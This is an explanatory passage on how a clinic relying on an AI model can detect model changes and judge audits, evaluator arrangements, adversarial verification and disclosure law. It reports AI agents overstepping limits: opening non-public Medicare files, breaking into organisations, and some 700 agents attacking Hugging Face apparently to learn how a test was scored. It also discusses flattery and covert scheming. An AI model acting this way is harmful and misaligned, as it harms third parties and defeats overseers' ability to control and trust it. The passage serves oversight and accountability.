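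This method reached an accuracy of 0.90 on altered copies of nine small models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best method that used only answers reached 0.61 at the same cost. The first method's accuracy was still 0.87 when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning. A separate trial on 53 commercial endpoints found eight lasting changes in 23 days. One of them matches the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. A customer who had not read the changelog might not have known about the switch.

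Neither method shows what changed or whether it matters. A harmless change of GPU can trigger an alarm, while a setting that makes answers shorter may leave the first token unchanged. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep its answers to them constant. The clinic could use these methods as a cheap way to tell when to look more closely, but only if its reseller allowed such prompts and passed them on without adding instructions.

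### How long a safety test stays valid

A safety test measures one combination of weights, instructions, filters and settings. Its result applies to the next version only if the update did not change the tested behaviour. Fine-tuning normally changes weights throughout the model, so training on one subject can affect answers on others. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Xiangyu Qi and others that fine-tuning can weaken a safety-trained model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it.

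OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows that the developer can make the same mistake. OpenAI wanted to make the model more helpful, but says it weakened the signal that had restrained flattery. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, so they did not cover this problem. The case is limited evidence about other safeguards, because OpenAI did not report that the model had become more willing to help with tasks such as building weapons. But tests of the previous version could not have shown whether the update had changed that.

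OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. An outside evaluation that took three months would probably have described a version no longer in use. A fixed model ID doesn't solve this problem, because the developer may still change the safety filters around the model. Changes to the model's instructions also need new tests. If one line about brevity can measurably reduce the quality of code, another might affect how a model handles a question about suicide.

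### What a careful user can do

The clinic could ask its reseller to use a fixed version and report any change to its own instructions. It could also keep a private regression test, which checks that a new version still does what the old one did. A doctor might take 200 old letters, remove the patients' names and list the doses and follow-up tasks that each summary must contain. The clinic would run the letters through the service every week, and through any replacement model before switching to it, and count the missing items.

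If an update causes the model to omit a dose from 2% of letters, the chance that at least one of the 200 summaries will show the error is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If the error affects only one letter in 1,000, the chance falls to 18%. The clinic should keep the test on its own computers, because developers retire tools as well as models. OpenAI plans to shut down its Evals platform, which customers could use to run such tests, on 30 November 2026.

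Six months' notice should give the clinic time to compare the old and new versions. While it stays on the old version, it may miss improvements, including safety fixes.

A regression test can only find problems that appear under the conditions of the test. It will miss a planted rule about one drug if none of the 200 letters names that drug. At its initial rate of 0.8%, Anthropic's routing error would have affected only one or two of the 200 requests, and those answers might still have been good. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that started a new session for each question would never have triggered it. The clinic's doctors should therefore also compare some of each week's real summaries with the original letters.

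## How far can audits, disclosure and law stand in for a user's own checks?

The clinic's doctors can compare summaries with letters, but they can't inspect a training run or search a model's weights. An auditor could do some of this for every customer at once. The clinic would then have to trust the auditor, so an audit helps only if the clinic has better evidence for trusting the auditor than for trusting the developer. The auditor should be independent of the developer, have enough access to test the developer's claims, confirm that customers get the model it examined, and be free to publish its findings.

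An audit also needs a specific claim to check, such as "we delete letters after 30 days" rather than "we take privacy seriously". Brundage and colleagues called such specific statements "verifiable claims" in 2020. They wanted outside audits as an alternative to developers assessing themselves, and recommended a task force to work out how to conduct the audits and how to pay for them, though who should pay is still unsettled six years later.

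### What the auditor can see

An auditor who can only send prompts to a hosted model is in much the same position as the clinic, but with more time and skill. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks, study the model's internal computation, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. They also wanted auditors to see material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. Scanners would still miss some planted behaviour, but an auditor with the training records could also look for its source.

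Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which would let readers judge how much an audit could have missed.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, mostly through black-box access | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
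| 2 | Spends months with partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, internal documents and staff | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitors the company for years, with white-box access to every model and authority to examine anything | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
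| 4 | Checks continuously with several separate teams, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors could already work at the first level when the proposal appeared. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues expected the second to become practical during 2026, given some investment, but considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible for now. A second-level audit would help the clinic with its fourth assumption, that test results are complete and honest, because the auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and could notice if the developer had published only its best results. It would be much weaker evidence that the developer had not planted a backdoor.

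An audit can also be accurate about what it examined and still mislead its readers. A developer may protect its flagship model well but build a version with fewer safeguards for a particular customer, or it may loosen a filter a week after the auditor leaves. From the second level up, auditors would therefore compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the one in use, much as Gao and colleagues compared answers. Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to lapse automatically when the developer changes something the conclusion depended on.

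Another problem for the clinic is that the proposal covers only companies that develop the most capable models, so even a perfect audit of the developer would not cover the reseller, which only builds a product on the developer's model.

### What other industries have learned

People already rely on outside inspectors for food, aircraft and company accounts. Financial auditors routinely read confidential records and publish an opinion without revealing them, so trade secrets alone are no reason for a developer to refuse an audit. If 10,000 customers relied on the same $1 million audit, it would cost the equivalent of $100 each, and no clinic could investigate a developer for that. There is also some evidence that outsiders find faults in AI systems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and identified safety problems that the developers then fixed.

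Governments usually wait for a disaster before they require checks. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Honest developers also have a reason to want their rivals audited, because one company's failure can damage a whole industry. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, customers distrusted other producers too.

Audits have also failed in these industries. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had not prevented. Brundage and colleagues cite both to illustrate the danger of auditors earning most of their income from a few large clients. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators had left too much of the plane's certification to Boeing. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, which is much more than auditors promise.

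Unlike accountants, AI auditors also have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to settle whether a developer of advanced models has passed. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by people who work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in seeing auditing grow, although they are frank about its failures elsewhere.

### Payment and permission to publish

In financial auditing, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for the five largest AI developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its fees from each. Payment that doesn't depend on the findings removes the most direct incentive to favor the client, but an auditor may still worry about being hired again. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues therefore want researchers to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them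 dependent on the companies they audit, and wanted progress by the end of 2026.

Secrecy has limited several published reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether a malicious user could fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss to become dangerous. It made 17 recommendations, but METR described the review's scope as "intentionally narrow" and had to submit the text to OpenAI for approval. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed these terms, which helps, but readers can't tell what it would have written without them. A company can influence a report without using its veto if the auditor leaves out whatever it expects the company to reject.

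METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) handled secrecy better, by telling readers whether the material they couldn't see mattered. It covers the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might work against those companies' intentions. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

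METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. For a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR had used internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. All of these came from the company under review, so a company determined to deceive METR would have had many opportunities to do so.

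### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company and can talk privately to its staff. They would also see what senior risk assessors see and be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for narrow reasons such as security or customers' privacy.

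Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to standing in for a user's own checks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly if it considers a redaction unjustified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. That comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its regulator.

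METR still can't see customer data. That protects the clinic's patients, but it also means METR can't check stored letters to see whether Anthropic has kept any for too long. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is examining biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The open letter would rule out an evaluator with significant business ties like these.

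OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's six researchers will spend four months testing four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for secretly working against their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

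UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see only what relates to the agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

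Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

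One advantage of the narrow scope is that Apollo's four claims are specific enough for evidence to count against them. But none of them covers where OpenAI got its training data, which model answers a customer, or what happens to prompts. The clinic could read an entirely favourable report and still learn nothing about most of its nine assumptions.

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe the account will probably tell auditors less.

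### Making rivals check each other

If the clinic can't find an auditor it trusts, it may be able to use two parties who disagree. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study a verifier who questions two provers to learn which of two models makes fewer errors. The provers have more computing power or knowledge than the verifier, and at least one is honest, but the verifier doesn't know which.

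Suppose two developers offer the clinic models that mark letters as urgent or not urgent. On a collection of a million letters, the models give different answers for only 100. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only those 100 letters can show which is better. A doctor who read 1,000 letters at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of them. With a prover from each developer, the clinic could use this simplified procedure:

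1. Ask both provers how many letters the models disagree about. If the totals differ, ask for the total in each half of the collection, choose a half where the provers differ, and divide it again. After about 20 divisions only one letter is left. The clinic runs both models on it and finds out which prover lied.
2. Choose a random sample of the disputed letters and ask both provers for the correct answer to each.
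3. If the provers give the same answer, accept it, because one of them is honest. If they differ, have a doctor read that one letter. The prover who got it wrong is dishonest, and the clinic relies on the other from then on.
4. Choose the model that made fewer errors in the sample.

A doctor has to read at most one letter. If L is a model's error rate, Canetti and colleagues prove that a procedure of this type will, with high probability, choose a model for which

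L(chosen model) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(better model)

The clinic can make ε as small as it likes, but communication with the provers grows with 1/ε². With ε = 0.1, if the better model makes 50 errors in a million letters, the chosen one makes at most 55. This limit applies when each answer is either right or wrong and every input has equal weight. For other ways of scoring and weighting, the factor rises from 1 + ε to 3 + ε, so the limit would be 155 errors. With only one prover, the verifier would need the correct answer for almost every possible input to get a comparable guarantee.

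The method fails if both provers tell the same lie, because the clinic then has no disagreement to investigate. Canetti and colleagues argue that competitors with opposite goals can often take the place of an honest prover, and point to related systems that pay people to tell the truth. Two developers who bought mislabelled data from the same supplier might still make the same mistake without either one lying.

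The clinic must also be able to get the correct answer for any letter it chooses. If it could learn the answers only for letters that happened to arrive, it would need at least 50,000 of them to detect a difference of 20 errors in a million. Doctors may not even agree on what counts as a correct summary.

The provers can run both models on a million stored letters, but they can't try every letter that a specialist might write. Canetti and colleagues prove that a method that works for all models can require the provers to do exponentially more work as the input gets longer. Even with access to the weights, this difficulty remains if certain well-known problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. A rival could point to a planted trigger it already knew about, but would otherwise have little chance of finding it.

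### How quickly failures came to light

The clinic's ninth assumption was that somebody would notice failures and disclose them. Several incidents in 2026 test it, but only for failures that eventually became public.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, according to SBS News and The Straits Times. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew, so a rule requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened it by at most about six weeks.

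The attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, took place between 11 and 13 July. Three organisations each explained a different part of it.

| Organisation | What it established | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Somebody had attacked its systems | Disclosed on 16 July |
| OpenAI | Its own agents had probably done it | 20 July |
| METR | About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | Published on 26 August |

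Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. METR's investigation, published alongside reports by OpenAI and Redwood Research, concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how a test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could hardly have established this motive alone, because the evidence was in the agents' messages and reasoning. But METR's account came more than six weeks after the attack, and METR needed records from inside OpenAI to write it.

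Outside testers sometimes notice a problem before the developer does. OpenAI says that Britain's AI Security Institute began a routine cyber evaluation on 25 July and told the company on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope. The evaluators reported this only nine days after starting, and they were already watching the models closely. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, the earliest in April.

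In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The number is an allegation, and it doesn't show how many incidents OpenAI had failed to disclose.

Disclosure is likely to be less reliable for the failures that matter most to the clinic, such as a dose missing from a summary, than for break-ins. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, and the victim has every reason to investigate. A missing dose leaves no such traces, so neither the clinic nor the developer may ever learn of the error if the clinic's doctors don't compare the summary with the letter.

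### What the law lets a user check

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. The clinic can't use these powers, but it benefits if developers expect the Commission to use them. The clinic can also read the summary of training data that the Act requires developers to publish. The summary describes the main sources without listing every document. The clinic could use it to spot a contradiction with the developer's advertising, but not to find out whether a particular patient's letter was included.

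American measures deal more with audits. The table shows what a customer could learn from each. The two California entries describe the 2025 versions of the bills.

| Measure | What it provides for | What the clinic could check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | Whether an audit took place, and whatever the public report contains |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies, approved by the state, that certify AI models | Whether an approved body had certified the model |
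| California AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct | Whether the auditor was registered |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A voluntary promise by six companies to use outside auditors or evaluators | Whether the developer signed, and what its evaluators publish |

A register of auditors would help a clinic that has never heard of METR or Apollo, but registration doesn't prove that an auditor is competent or had enough access. The accord isn't legally enforceable, but it has had some effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they announced their evaluators.

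Developers may also create a shared body to set standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate one another under government supervision. If such a body assigned the auditors, developers could no longer pick their own, but they might still strongly influence its standards.

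Most of these efforts focus on large-scale harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues compared California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with four categories of risk and found that the two laws only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems. The EU's code of practice covers it fully, but regulators mostly have catastrophes in mind, and an update that drops the dose from 2% of one clinic's summaries is a much smaller problem.

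The clinic may get further with its own contract. Besides a fixed version of the model, it could require the reseller to pass on any notice of a fault within three days and to supply the full audit report instead of a certificate. If the reseller broke a promise, the clinic could claim compensation without waiting for a regulator. But the clinic would first have to discover the breach, and the three-day limit starts only when the reseller or the developer knows about a fault. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not know of the fault for at least six weeks.
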